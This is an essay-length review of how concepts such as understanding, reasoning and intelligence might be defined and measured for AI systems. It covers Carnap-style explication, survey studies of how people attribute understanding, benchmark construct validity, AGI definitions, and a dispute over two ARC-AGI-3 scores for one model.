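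The remaining senses are understanding a subject, a sentence or a person, and working something out from what one already knows. Even then the question is incomplete, as Nicod's was. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, write it as "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is what it may or may not understand. S could be language models in general, one trained model, the same model with internet access, or a model together with the person prompting it. T could be English syntax or a particular patient. Specifying S and T still doesn't tell us what understanding requires, and people could have at least four different things in mind.

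### Performance, process, mind and trust

A hotel manager who asks whether a chatbot understands Portuguese probably wants to know how well it will handle the messages guests send next week. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) gives a mathematical definition of understanding in this performance-based sense, in which an agent understands a subject if it answers satisfactorily across a chosen range of questions. There are usually too many questions to ask them all, so the paper works out what a sample can show. If the chatbot gets at least 5% of guests' questions wrong, the chance that it answers all 59 of a random sample correctly is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A perfect score on 59 questions is therefore good evidence of an error rate below 5%, but only for questions from the same pool. The paper adds that an answer with an explanation is worth more than a bare answer, because the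 explanation in effect answers many other similar questions.

A mathematics teacher who asks whether a homework app really reasons is more likely to be asking about process. She has met pupils who know that 7 × 8 is 56 but can't use it to work out 7 × 9. She wants to know whether the app reaches its answers by a method that will still work when she changes the problem, or by recall and shortcuts.

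Chen and colleagues describe two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP finds the time in a table of measurements, and EQUATION calculates the distance from d = ½gt². On one imagined test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. A scientist who thinks understanding consists in benchmark performance will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, but one who treats the score as indirect evidence of how a program works internally will choose EQUATION.

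But if the table has entries only for whole seconds, LOOK-UP gives no distance for a fall of 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives about 31 metres. This is awkward for the people whom *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls "indifferentists", who think we needn't worry about how a model works as long as it produces the outputs we want. Those outputs include answers to questions that nobody has tried yet, and knowing how a system works is one of the few ways to predict how it will answer them. So even the hotel manager has some reason to ask how a system works.

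A widower who talks to a companion app every evening may ask whether it understands what he has lost. He wants to know whether there is a mind at the other end that grasps or feels what he says, so a high score on a test about bereavement would not answer him. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that the girl hasn't had the experience, not that she is misusing the word. A good process doesn't settle the widower's question either, since EQUATION's process is sound and nobody supposes that it feels anything.

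Finally, a patient deciding whether to skip an appointment may ask whether an app understands her blood results. She wants to know whether she can rely on what the app tells her and whom she can blame if it is wrong. *Large Language Models in Oncology* likewise predicts that the level of true machine understanding will influence how far we trust these systems and how much autonomy they get in cancer care. But people don't always decide whether something understands before they rely on it. Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, found that lay people could tell a language model's legal advice from a lawyer's and still favoured the model's. Relying on something also doesn't mean we hold it responsible, since we blame the manufacturer if a thermometer misleads us.

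These four questions don't cover everything people mean by "understand". Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex from their sessions. Another Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that sessions with her would have left it in exactly the same state. Some of us will want to say that it understands only the first Alex, which makes understanding depend partly on the system's history. This intuition is real, but few people buying a chatbot will need to decide whether it is correct.

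One word probably covers all these questions because their answers usually go together in human beings. Someone who can explain how a fuse works can usually replace one, and we are usually right to take her advice about it. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* uses the term "monophonic paradigm" for the general assumption that understanding sits in one place, supports every ability it confers, and reliably shows in all of them. The paper's counterexample is a relay jury, in which one panel of jurors follows another and only the notes on the table carry over. The verdict doesn't come directly from any single place where somebody understood the case. If language models are similar, as the paper argues, we can't safely infer one ability from another as we do with people.

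### Checking a definition against ordinary use

A researcher who offers an exact replacement for "understands" could test how similar it is to the ordinary concept by comparing the results it gives with people's judgements. Schupbach (2010), in *Comparing Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Power*, did this for "explains" in the urn experiment that tested his measure ℰ. ℰ is the difference between P(h | e) and P(h | not-e) divided by their sum, and it runs from −1 to 1. Urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white, urn B held 15 black and 25 white, and a coin toss decided which urn was used. Schupbach drew ten balls without replacement. After each draw, 26 students marked how well each of the two hypotheses explained the results so far, which gave 520 judgements in total. The students also estimated the probability of each hypothesis.

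If the first ball is black, the probability of urn A is 2/3. If it had been white, the probability would have been 2/7. So ℰ for urn A is (2/3 − 2/7) / (2/3 + 2/7) = 0.4, which makes urn A a fairly good explanation. For urn B the value is about −0.36.

Schupbach put the marks on the same scale and subtracted each measure's value from them. These are some of the results when he used the probabilities that the students themselves had given:

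| Measure | Average gap | Spread of the gaps (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ℰ | −0.015 | 0.335 |
| Probability of the hypothesis, rescaled | −0.095 | 0.313 |
| Karl Popper's measure | 0.077 | 0.352 |
| David Glass's measure, based on coherence | 0.749 | 0.551 |

The average gap for ℰ was the only one that did not differ significantly from zero, and Schupbach concluded that ℰ comes closest to what people judge. That conclusion is a little generous, because an average near zero means that the marks above and below ℰ cancelled out. The spread was 0.335, so the marks typically differed from ℰ by about a third of a unit on a two-unit scale.

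He also calculated a total distance from the squared gaps, which can't cancel. By that standard, ℰ came closest for urn B, but Popper's measure and the plain probability of the hypothesis both did better for urn A. When Schupbach replaced the students' probabilities with the correct ones, Popper's measure did better than ℰ for both urns. So ℰ is one of the better descriptions of how people judge explanations in this setting, but the experiment doesn't show that it is the best.

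His reason for preferring distance to correlation applies to AI benchmarks too. Two sets of numbers can be perfectly correlated and still be far apart, like the same temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A benchmark could rank systems just as people would and still put the line between understanding and not understanding in the wrong place.

Data of this kind help most when theorists' own intuitions conflict. In *Explanatory Power and Explanatory Justice*, Schupbach and Sprenger (2014) reply to two critics, Vincenzo Crupi and Katya Tentori, about a case like this one. "The coin is fair" is a bad explanation of ten tails in a row. Suppose we add a thousand irrelevant facts about dice to the ten tails. Crupi and Tentori say the hypothesis is just as bad an explanation of the whole collection. Schupbach and Sprenger say it has become nearly neutral, since it has no bearing on most of what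 we are now explaining. They went back to the urn data to keep the dispute from becoming "a mere battle of intuitions".

Someone who cares mainly about fruitfulness may consider all this irrelevant. Zoologists didn't survey ordinary usage before they excluded whales from the category of fish. If psychologists found a measure that supported better laws than ℰ, they could adopt it even if it didn't match students' judgments in urn experiments.

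That is a good reason not to let a survey choose between two candidates for a scientific concept. But Pinder says that a concept must be sufficiently similar to the original to be a candidate, and data can show whether it is. And the people who ask "Does it understand?" are often people like the hotel manager or the widower, who aren't trying to improve a science. A researcher may invent whatever concept her theory needs, but if she reports the result to them as "understanding", she has to know what they will conclude from it.

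She could also avoid the word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, recommend new words for the concepts that machines form. Researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was favourable or unfavourable, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather label its concept "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from ours in ways nobody has yet worked out. Carnap took the same precaution when he wrote *piscis* for the zoologist's concept of fish. This keeps researchers from misleading their readers, but it doesn't answer the widower's question.

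### When people say that a person understands

*Depth and deference* (2015) provides some direct evidence of how people apply the word "understands" to one another. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo gave American adults short stories online and asked how far they agreed that a character "knows why" or "understands why" something happened. The researchers expected "understands why" to require a deeper explanation than "knows why".

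| Experiment | Adults | Story | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | Richard has heard that general relativity explains oddities in Mercury's orbit, but can't answer any follow-up question | People agreed more that he knows why than that he understands why |
| 2 | 99 | Edward learns in stages how an asteroid killed the dinosaurs | Both ratings rose as he learned more, but "understands" lagged behind "knows" at every stage after total ignorance |
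| 3 | 65 | Eight people each make an "X" appear on a screen, and know anything from almost nothing to everything about how | "Understands" was the better guide to whom people would consult about a computer problem (average correlations of 0.74 and 0.68) |
| 4 | 47 | The same eight people | "Understands" was the better guide to who could fix such a problem or advise on it (0.72 and 0.62) |

When people in the third experiment were asked only who would know how to produce an "X", the two words predicted their answers equally well. So "understands" seems to be connected with handling other problems in the same field, not just the one in the story. Wilkenfeld and colleagues think we use the word partly to pick out experts we should listen to, though they accept that a correlation doesn't prove this.

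On this evidence, people who say that somebody understands care about performance on new problems and about trust. We can't tell whether they care about process separately, because the stories describe a character's understanding mostly by what he could or couldn't say if asked. Someone who had memorised a very long script would fit the stories about deeper understanding nearly as well as someone who had worked everything out. The researchers also excluded many people, mostly for not finishing or for failing reading checks. In the first experiment they excluded 188, more than they kept, so the results describe careful readers.

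There is less evidence about what people mean by "reasons". *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* reports that people rate deliberation above intuition on complex reasoning tasks, which suggests that they care about how someone reaches an answer. But a person can prefer careful thought and still call a quick hunch "reasoning".

### What people attribute to AI systems

In a 2022 survey, language-technology researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language. Models have changed so much since then that the result is out of date, but the split was hard to interpret even at the time, because a researcher thinking of performance could say yes and one thinking of experience could say no without disagreeing about any fact.

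A later survey of the German public has a similar problem. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* reports a knowledge test given to a representative sample. Close to half the participants believed that language models have learned to understand language like a human, and many others answered "don't know". The researchers counted this belief as a likely misconception because a machine may reach its results very differently from a person. They were therefore treating the statement as a claim about process. A participant who agreed with it, but meant only that a chatbot can follow what she types, would have been marked wrong.

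Other studies have asked about minds more directly. The review *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites one in which most US participants attributed at least some conscious experience to language models, and those more familiar with AI attributed more. In another, a model seemed more conscious to people when it used phrases like "I might be wrong", took an emotional tone or mentioned its own past. These studies show that people will give an opinion about an AI system's experience if a researcher asks for one, but not that experience is what they mean by "understands".

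*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on how the mental states people attribute to a model relate to their trust in it. The researchers distinguish experience, such as emotions and consciousness, from intelligence, which includes reasoning and planning. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, people's attributions varied along distinct dimensions, and these predicted trust in a model's advice in ways that judgements of intelligence alone did not. This is evidence that people's views about an AI system's mind need not match their willingness to rely on it. It also suggests that asking whether a model "reasons" may be less about feelings than asking whether it "understands", but the researchers chose to group reasoning under intelligence, and the participants may not share that grouping.

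The wording of a survey can also change the answer. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) found that describing models as companions affects which mental capacities people attribute to them. Other participants read an explanation of how the models work and then took a short quiz, which asked for the name of the mechanism that models use "to understand the context of a sentence". The answer is "attention", a technical term for how a model weighs the other words in a text. The researchers were studying whether people attribute minds to these systems, yet they used "understand" in a sense unrelated to having a mind. If they can do this without noticing, a respondent who ticks "it understands me" may also be using the word that way.

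*The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review that found that users similarly ascribe beliefs and goals to systems they admit have none. It also reports that people treat fluent text as evidence of understanding, even when the system's failures on unfamiliar tasks suggest otherwise. If that is right, people use "understanding" to mean something behind the output, which could be a process or a mind, and not just the fluent output itself.

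*Six misconceptions about large language models* proposes to replace the question "does it have a mind?" with "which tasks can it reliably perform?" This changes the subject for the widower but not for the hotel manager, who was already asking about performance.

### An experiment that would separate the questions

The best evidence concerns people's judgements about one another, where "understands" is associated with performance and trust. People express views about AI systems' minds when researchers ask about them, and those views are related to trust in a complicated way. None of these studies shows which of the four questions someone is asking when she applies "understands" to a machine, and there is almost no evidence about "reasons".

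A better study would start with people who have just asked the question for their own purposes, such as teachers choosing an app or patients using one. Before suggesting any definition, researchers would ask them what they would do if the answer were yes and if it were no.

An experiment could then vary the facts one at a time. Participants might read about a system that diagnoses faults in household wiring. The system would solve either 95 or 40 of 100 new faults, and it would either work from a model of the circuit or match the fault to a stored solution. Each version would also stipulate whether the system has any experience, since nobody knows how to check. These combinations make eight versions, and four more would describe a human electrician, varying only success and method. Each participant would read one version and say whether the system or the electrician understands wiring and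 reasons about faults, whether they would follow the advice, and who is to blame if it starts a fire. With 100 people for each version, the study would need 1,200.

If ratings of "understands" fell when only the method changed, we would know that process matters to people apart from performance. But many participants will doubt that stored solutions could fix 95 new faults, and will rate the system lower because they expect it to fail. The researchers would have to ask each participant how many of the next 100 faults they expect it to solve, and check that the answers don't differ between methods.

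They should also run the study in more than one language and give participants different reasons for asking. People may well want different things from a system when they are choosing it for a job and when they are confiding in it. If so, "understands" would need more than one explicatum, as Carnap found with "probability".

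## Definitions of machine intelligence measured against Carnap's requirements

A few researchers have used Carnap's four requirements to choose a definition of intelligence in general. The computer scientist Pei Wang did so in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Joseph Chen reports in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) that Wang adapted the requirements into criteria for a working definition. Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment when its knowledge and resources are insufficient.

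Wang used "adapt" to mean effort more than success. For example, a lost walker who follows a stream downhill is making good use of the little he knows, even if the stream ends in a bog. The term also covers changing the environment to suit the system. Wang's condition that the system must work with insufficient knowledge would exclude Block's machine, which has a stored reply to everything. This counts towards the definition's similarity to the ordinary concept, since most people who hear how that machine works deny that it is intelligent.

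In a 2018 survey that Chen cites, researchers and engineers rated nine definitions of intelligence. Wang's was the most popular, and 56% agreed or strongly agreed with it. This is some evidence that the definition fits what specialists mean by the word, but the survey included no one else.

### Chen's six candidates

Chen wants a single definition that lets us compare one AI system with another and with a person. He hopes that "more intelligent" will mean the same in "this AI agent is more intelligent than that one" as in "she is more intelligent than he". He interprets two of Carnap's requirements in his own way. For exactness, he asks that each important word in a definition mean the same for people and machines. "Memory" fails because we can add memory to a computer but not to a person. He judges fruitfulness by whether researchers have the resources to test the definition and whether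 those who do better on the test also do better in similar real situations.

He grades six existing definitions and then his own, which adds a second condition to the sixth. His verdicts come to roughly this:

| Intelligence is... | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An IQ score | Too narrow | Good | Proven for people, doubtful for AI | Poor |
| Solving complex problems | Doubtful | Poor | Doubtful | Excellent |
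| Maximising reward | Poor | Doubtful | Poor for comparing people with AI | Excellent |
| Adapting to an environment | Too broad | Good | Hard to test fully | Very good |
| Learning efficiently | Poor | Doubtful | Satisfactory | Weaker |
| Predicting | Incomplete | Doubtful | High | Excellent |
| Predicting and benefiting | Best of all | Better than prediction alone | High | Slightly weaker |

Defining intelligence as an IQ score is easy to apply to machines, since an AI agent that scores 130 counts as being as intelligent as a person who scores 130. But infants, animals and people who can't read get no score, and Chen thinks it absurd to say that they have no intelligence. He also mentions the psychologist James Flynn's finding that average scores rose by 5 to 25 points a generation, which many scholars think is more than intelligence rose. An AI system may also have seen the questions,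 or similar ones, during training. Wang had warned that researchers who aim at a high score might build a separate specialized system for each part of the test. Chen concludes that the definition has worked well in psychology but would work badly as a universal one.

Defining intelligence as adaptation to a wide range of environments is too broad. Tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, and some viruses can infect several species, but hardly anyone calls either intelligent. The definition could require the adaptation to come from the creature's beliefs and desires, but Chen replies that this would make it harder to test and less exact. He adds that a definition based on success in given environments gives too little weight to planning for changes that haven't happened yet.

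Chen objects to defining intelligence as learning efficiency mainly because it gives the wrong ranking. Studies show that children learn better than adults, so on this definition people become less intelligent as they grow up. AI systems can take in hundreds of thousands of examples in a short time, so they would be far more intelligent than people, which he says contradicts the prevailing view.

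In the second of these objections, Chen says that the definition in François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) assumes unlimited data and computing power. This seems to rest on a misreading. Chollet wanted to measure how much skill a system gains relative to what it knew at the start and how much experience it had, because a developer with unlimited data can train a system to acquire almost any skill. By this standard, a system that needs a hundred thousand examples to learn what a child learns from five is a poor learner, even if it processes them quickly. The objection about children is better, though it depends on whether children still learn more efficiently than adults once we allow for what adults already know.

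Chen likes prediction best of the six. A system that predicts well in a test will probably predict well in similar conditions outside it, and predictions are easy to check. But a weather-forecasting program predicts well, and people don't consider it intelligent. And if two people both foresee rain and only one takes an umbrella, they count as equally intelligent under this definition. So he proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction".

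The second condition fixes the umbrella case. It also deals with a problem Chen finds in reward maximisation, that a high reward may be luck. A child who waits for a second marshmallow may have foreseen the gain or may just have been slow to grab the first. Chen's definition requires the benefit to come from the prediction.

### Whether Chen's own definition passes

Chen says that the AI agents businesses now use aren't intelligent on his definition, because they don't predict without being prompted or don't seek a benefit. This differs greatly from ordinary use, since people disagree about how intelligent these systems are, and many say that one model is smarter than another, which is the kind of comparison Chen set out to explain. He defends the result by saying that people today often perceive AI agents as lacking intelligence, even though he counts it against learning efficiency that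 it rates machines higher than people do.

The definition may not even have this consequence. Chen's example of intelligence on a small scale is a chess player who foresees the result of a move and plays it to gain an advantage. A chess program does the same when it works out what each move would lead to, gives every resulting position a value and picks the best. Chen himself uses chess programs to explain what he means by valuing a state. He could reply that the program only starts calculating when its opponent moves, but the human player's turn also starts then.

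Chen tests the definition of intelligence as complex problem solving by imagining a man inside an immensely strong and precise robot. The man can now solve more problems but is no more intelligent, so Chen concludes that the definition is wrong. But the man also gets more benefit from his predictions, because he sees a truck coming just as he did before and can now always jump clear. Chen's own definition therefore fails the same test. Chen suggests elsewhere that we should compare subjects with equal motor abilities, which would rescue both definitions.

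Money creates the same problem as the robot. In another of Chen's examples, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One plans to use less oil until the price falls, while the other books olive presses and makes a fortune by renting them out. Chen infers that the second person is more intelligent, but that person may simply have had the cash for the deposit.

Chen's definition is less exact than he allows. He rejects reward maximisation partly because people and machines have no common reward. For example, a person may play a puzzle game for fun while the machine plays for points. "Benefit" has the same problem. In Chen's example of an animal licking its wound, observers will disagree about whether the animal is intelligent if they disagree about whether licking helps. He accepts this because the everyday concept is partly subjective as well. That may be a fair point about similarity, but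 a definition that gives two observers different answers isn't exact. His main argument for its exactness is that it matches human prediction more closely, which is also a claim about similarity.

Chen also gives no rule for combining the two conditions. Chen describes a test in a simulated world, where a robot has to say when to hang out the laundry and when to bring it in. The testers score its forecasts and check how wet the clothes are at the end. Suppose one robot is right about the weather on nine days out of ten and gets 60% of the clothes dry, and another is right on six days out of ten and gets 90% dry. Chen doesn't say which is more intelligent, even though the purpose of the definition was to compare systems.

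Chen's two signs of fruitfulness are worth having, but Carnap wanted a fruitful concept to yield general statements. Chen quotes Carnap's remark that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by an exact test, found no laws connecting it with anything else, and dropped it. Such a quantity would pass Chen's check for testability. He argues that simulated worlds make his definition easy to test, but he borrows them from researchers who study complex problem solving, so this is no reason to prefer his definition to theirs. By Carnap's standard, the IQ score is the most fruitful of the definitions, at least for people. It correlates with success at school, and a meta-analysis that Chen cites found a correlation of 0.43 with solving complex problems.

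Chen describes how Carnap found two concepts behind the word "probability", but he could have made more use of this example. Learning quickly, knowing a great deal and getting what one wants are different things, and people call all of them intelligent. Perhaps no single definition can fit because the candidates explicate different concepts. Chen sets this possibility aside at the start because two meanings would cause misunderstandings. He is right about the misunderstandings, but they don't show that "intelligence" has only one meaning.

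### How benchmark designers define what they measure

Most AI researchers build benchmarks for narrower attributes and report scores on them instead of arguing about universal definitions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews how carefully researchers define these attributes. Its subject is *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is said to measure.

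Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. A keyword search of titles and abstracts cut these to 2,189. A language model then removed papers that were clearly irrelevant, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. The reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about each, covering the attribute, tasks, scoring and claims.

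Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the attribute they set out to measure. The reviewers judged that 52.2% of those definitions were widely agreed and that 47.8% were contested, meaning that the attribute has many possible definitions or no clear one. In numbers of papers, that works out as follows:

| What the paper offers | Papers | Share of all 445 |
|---|---|---|
| A widely agreed definition | about 182 | 41% |
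| A contested definition | about 166 | 37% |
| No definition | about 97 | 22% |

We should treat the middle line with some caution because reviewers seem to disagree somewhat about whether a definition is contested. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Carnap would have worried more about the 97 papers that give no definition than about the 166 whose definitions are contested, because he thought a clear definition may still be useful when other people reject it. Bean and colleagues say something similar. They think stating a definition helps readers interpret the results even when nobody agrees on one, and they suggest also stating what the attribute excludes, for example that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning. Carnap's clarifying step uses counterexamples in much the same way.

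The other findings concern whether the tasks fit the definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27.0% took at least some questions from data that was easy to get. Such data can subtly distort the results. If a benchmark borrows problems from a mathematics exam that bans calculators, the examiners will have picked numbers that are easy to work with, and the scores won't measure how well a model handles awkward ones. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and 53.4% gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

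Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist. Designers should:

1. define the attribute, and measure its parts separately if it has parts;
2. keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score;
3. choose questions that represent the whole range of the task;
4. explain the limits of any data they reuse;
5. check whether models have already seen the questions;
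6. use statistics to compare models;
7. study the mistakes models make;
8. argue explicitly that the benchmark measures the attribute.

This advice is mostly sensible, but it deals more with exactness and making a test fit its definition than with whether the definition fits what the word already means. The review comes closest to that question when it discusses GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but ask for greater clarity when people extend the result to "logical reasoning".

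### A network of laws as a demand for fruitfulness

A designer could follow all eight recommendations and still produce a number unconnected to anything else of interest, like the time over 100 metres. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, asks for the connections first. A nomological network is a set of general statements, or laws, that link an attribute to other attributes and to things we can observe. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that an attribute such as reasoning gets its meaning from its place in such a network.

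Freiesleben prefers this to two later accounts of validity. On the psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben thinks nobody can yet show this for language models, since researchers who study their inner workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, like adding numbers or recalling facts about Paris. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead ask whether the evidence supports the way people use a score. Freiesleben does not object to this question, but says it gives researchers little help in working out what "reasoning" means.

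His procedure has four steps:

1. **Draw the network.** For reasoning, he starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three levels: narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and one general factor at the top. Reasoning should go with working memory, for instance, and he takes it to be independent of emotional intelligence.
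2. **Build a test for each task.** One task under reasoning is continuing a sequence such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The items must represent the task, the models must not have seen them, and two tests of the same task should give similar results.
3. **Combine the task scores and check the relationships.** The reasoning score is a weighted average. Across many models, it should rise with the score for working memory and show no connection with the score for emotional intelligence.
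4. **Resolve any conflicts.** If the scores don't show the expected pattern, either the tests or the network must change.

This asks for more than Carnap did. Zoologists could define their narrower concept of fish without the general statements that made it fruitful. Here the general statements are part of what gives the word its meaning, so a benchmark that enters into none of them doesn't measure reasoning. The procedure also preserves similarity. Freiesleben starts from a theory of human abilities because people who hear that a model "reasons" will expect whatever else goes with reasoning in a person. The network determines which of these expectations the tests must meet.

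The fourth step could change the subject. Freiesleben admits that revising the network amounts to revising the word's meaning. Suppose researchers find that a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. If they delete the link between the two, the network will fit the data again, but anyone who still infers good working memory from "it reasons well" will be wrong. He recommends doubting the benchmarks first, because their designers are still learning how to validate them. This is reasonable for now, although a researcher who keeps discarding tests until the human pattern appears will learn very little about machines.

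### Estimating abilities from thousands of scores

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, does the statistical part of this work without starting from a human theory. Kearns uses the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 sets of questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, on topics such as sarcasm, logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects.

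Psychologists often analyse scores like these with a *latent factor model*, which explains many scores by a few abilities that nobody observes directly:

x = Lf + e

Here x lists a model's scores, f lists its abilities, L gives how much each ability matters for each task, and e gives the error specific to each task. Suppose a task depends on one ability with weight 0.8 and on a second with weight 0.1. A model 2 units above average in the first and 1 unit below average in the second should score 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.5 units above average, plus the task's error, which can be positive or negative.

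With language models, this method tends to find one dominant ability behind all the scores. An earlier study that Kearns discusses named it "Artificial General Ability", after the general factor in human intelligence. Kearns suspects that it is mostly model size, measured in parameters (the values that training adjusts), because larger models do better at nearly everything. The thesis therefore proposes a *structured capabilities model*, in which size influences the abilities and the abilities influence the scores. It also replaces the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, since scores cannot exceed 100% and even the worst model will guess some multiple-choice answers correctly.

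Kearns reports how much of the variation that the tasks share each ability explains:

| Version | Uses an S-shaped curve? | Includes size? | Largest ability | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factor model | No | No | 72% | 16% | – |
| Curve only | Yes | No | 41% | 37% | 14% |
| Structured capabilities model | Yes | Yes | 41% | 36% | 14% |

Kearns concludes that the general ability was an illusion and that including size exposes it. The middle row doesn't support this, because the huge factor breaks up as soon as the curve replaces the straight line, and adding size then changes almost nothing. Size also explained only about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. In a separate analysis, Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. So size accounts for part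 of what the tasks have in common, and something Kearns hasn't identified accounts for the rest.

Some results favour the new method. Adding model size improves the balance between accuracy and complexity on the two standard measures Kearns uses. The three main abilities also look plausible. The first matters most for simple counting and parsing, and the second for tasks that require sensitivity to meaning, such as spotting sarcasm. The third appears mainly in the largest models and matters most for keeping track of several steps.

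The best test of fruitfulness is whether these abilities help predict something new. Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and used the abilities estimated from the other 18 to predict the best scores on it. The new method had a smaller average error than the main rival (1.156 against 1.473) and did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.64). These results aren't yet good evidence that the new concepts support better general statements than the old ones.

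Kearns and Freiesleben disagree about where to begin. Kearns calls it misguided to apply a whole theory of human abilities to language models, because people, unlike models, don't train on the test questions, and their scores can't be predicted from their size. If the aim is a science of language models, Kearns may well be right, and the best concepts may have no everyday names. But a parent who asks whether a tutoring program can reason has the human concept in mind. Someone would have to explain to her, in her terms, what follows from a high score on the third ability.

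### Defining artificial general intelligence

The term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, comes from specialists, so it has no ordinary usage comparable to the old use of "fish". It has still come to mean different things. OpenAI's charter of 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is about jobs, and a system could meet it without resembling a human mind. It also isn't very exact, since the economic value of a kind of work can fall sharply once a machine does it cheaply.

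In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues instead define AGI in terms of minds, as an AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure this with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which Freiesleben also uses. They give ten abilities 10% of the total each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. By their count, GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%.

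The definition does fairly well on similarity. People who ask whether a machine has general intelligence often mean whether it can do the range of mental work that an educated person can, and the ten abilities cover much of that range. The total score is a worse match. A system that forgets every conversation as soon as it ends could score zero for storing memories and full marks for everything else, for a total of 90%. Most people who hear "90% of the way to general intelligence" would expect such a system to be able to learn a new job over a few weeks, and it couldn't. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

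The definition is far more exact than OpenAI's, because it names the abilities and gives examples of tasks for each. The equal weights are exact too, but nothing in the theory requires them. A system with full marks in eight abilities and none in the two that concern long-term memory scores 80%. If those two abilities counted for 20% each and the other eight shared the rest equally, it would score 60%. Carnap allowed that every explication is partly a convention, but we still need to know what purpose this one serves.

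The definition is weakest on fruitfulness. People who score well on one of the ten abilities tend to score well on the others, so a person's total lets us predict how they will do on a task we haven't set. GPT-5, however, did very well in mathematics and got almost nothing for storing memories. Freiesleben cites the same paper as one of two studies suggesting that a model can be very good at reasoning and very poor at working memory, which conflicts with the network of relations among abilities found in people. If the general statements behind the theory don't hold for machines, two systems with a total of 60% may have hardly anything else in common. The ten separate scores are more promising, since researchers could test, for example, whether the score for storing memories predicts how well a system handles a month-long project.

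### One model with two scores

Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning led to a different kind of measure, the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks, which the ARC Prize Foundation runs. Its designers look for tasks that ordinary people can do and AI systems can't. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, gives the player a series of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50%, according to the revised version of the foundation's paper.

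On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test, showing it what is happening in the game and passing its moves back. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The Provider Adapter harness let Astra use features OpenAI had designed for managing context, which means choosing which parts of a long record the model is given at each moment.

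OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models, and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The Next Web criticized OpenAI more bluntly in the headline "OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model".

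The two scores don't contradict each other, because one is for Astra with a general-purpose harness and the other is for Astra with software built to suit it. The question "How well does Astra do on ARC-AGI-3?" is incomplete, as Nicod's sentence about ravens was, until we specify which system we mean. A researcher who wants to know which company has trained the best model should use the Standard figure, since otherwise she may be comparing harnesses. A customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's context features has more reason to look at the other figure. The objection that the harness did the work matters less to him, because he will be using those features too.

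The headline has a point about learning, though. The games are meant to test whether a player can work out something new, which includes deciding what to remember. If engineers designed the features that do this, they may deserve some of the credit, just as Block credited the programmers for his machine's conversation. How much they deserve depends on what the features do. A general method of summarising a long record would help with almost any task, but we would learn little about unfamiliar games from a method that the engineers had tuned to these ones. We could find out which kind the features are by running the same harness on games its designers had never seen.

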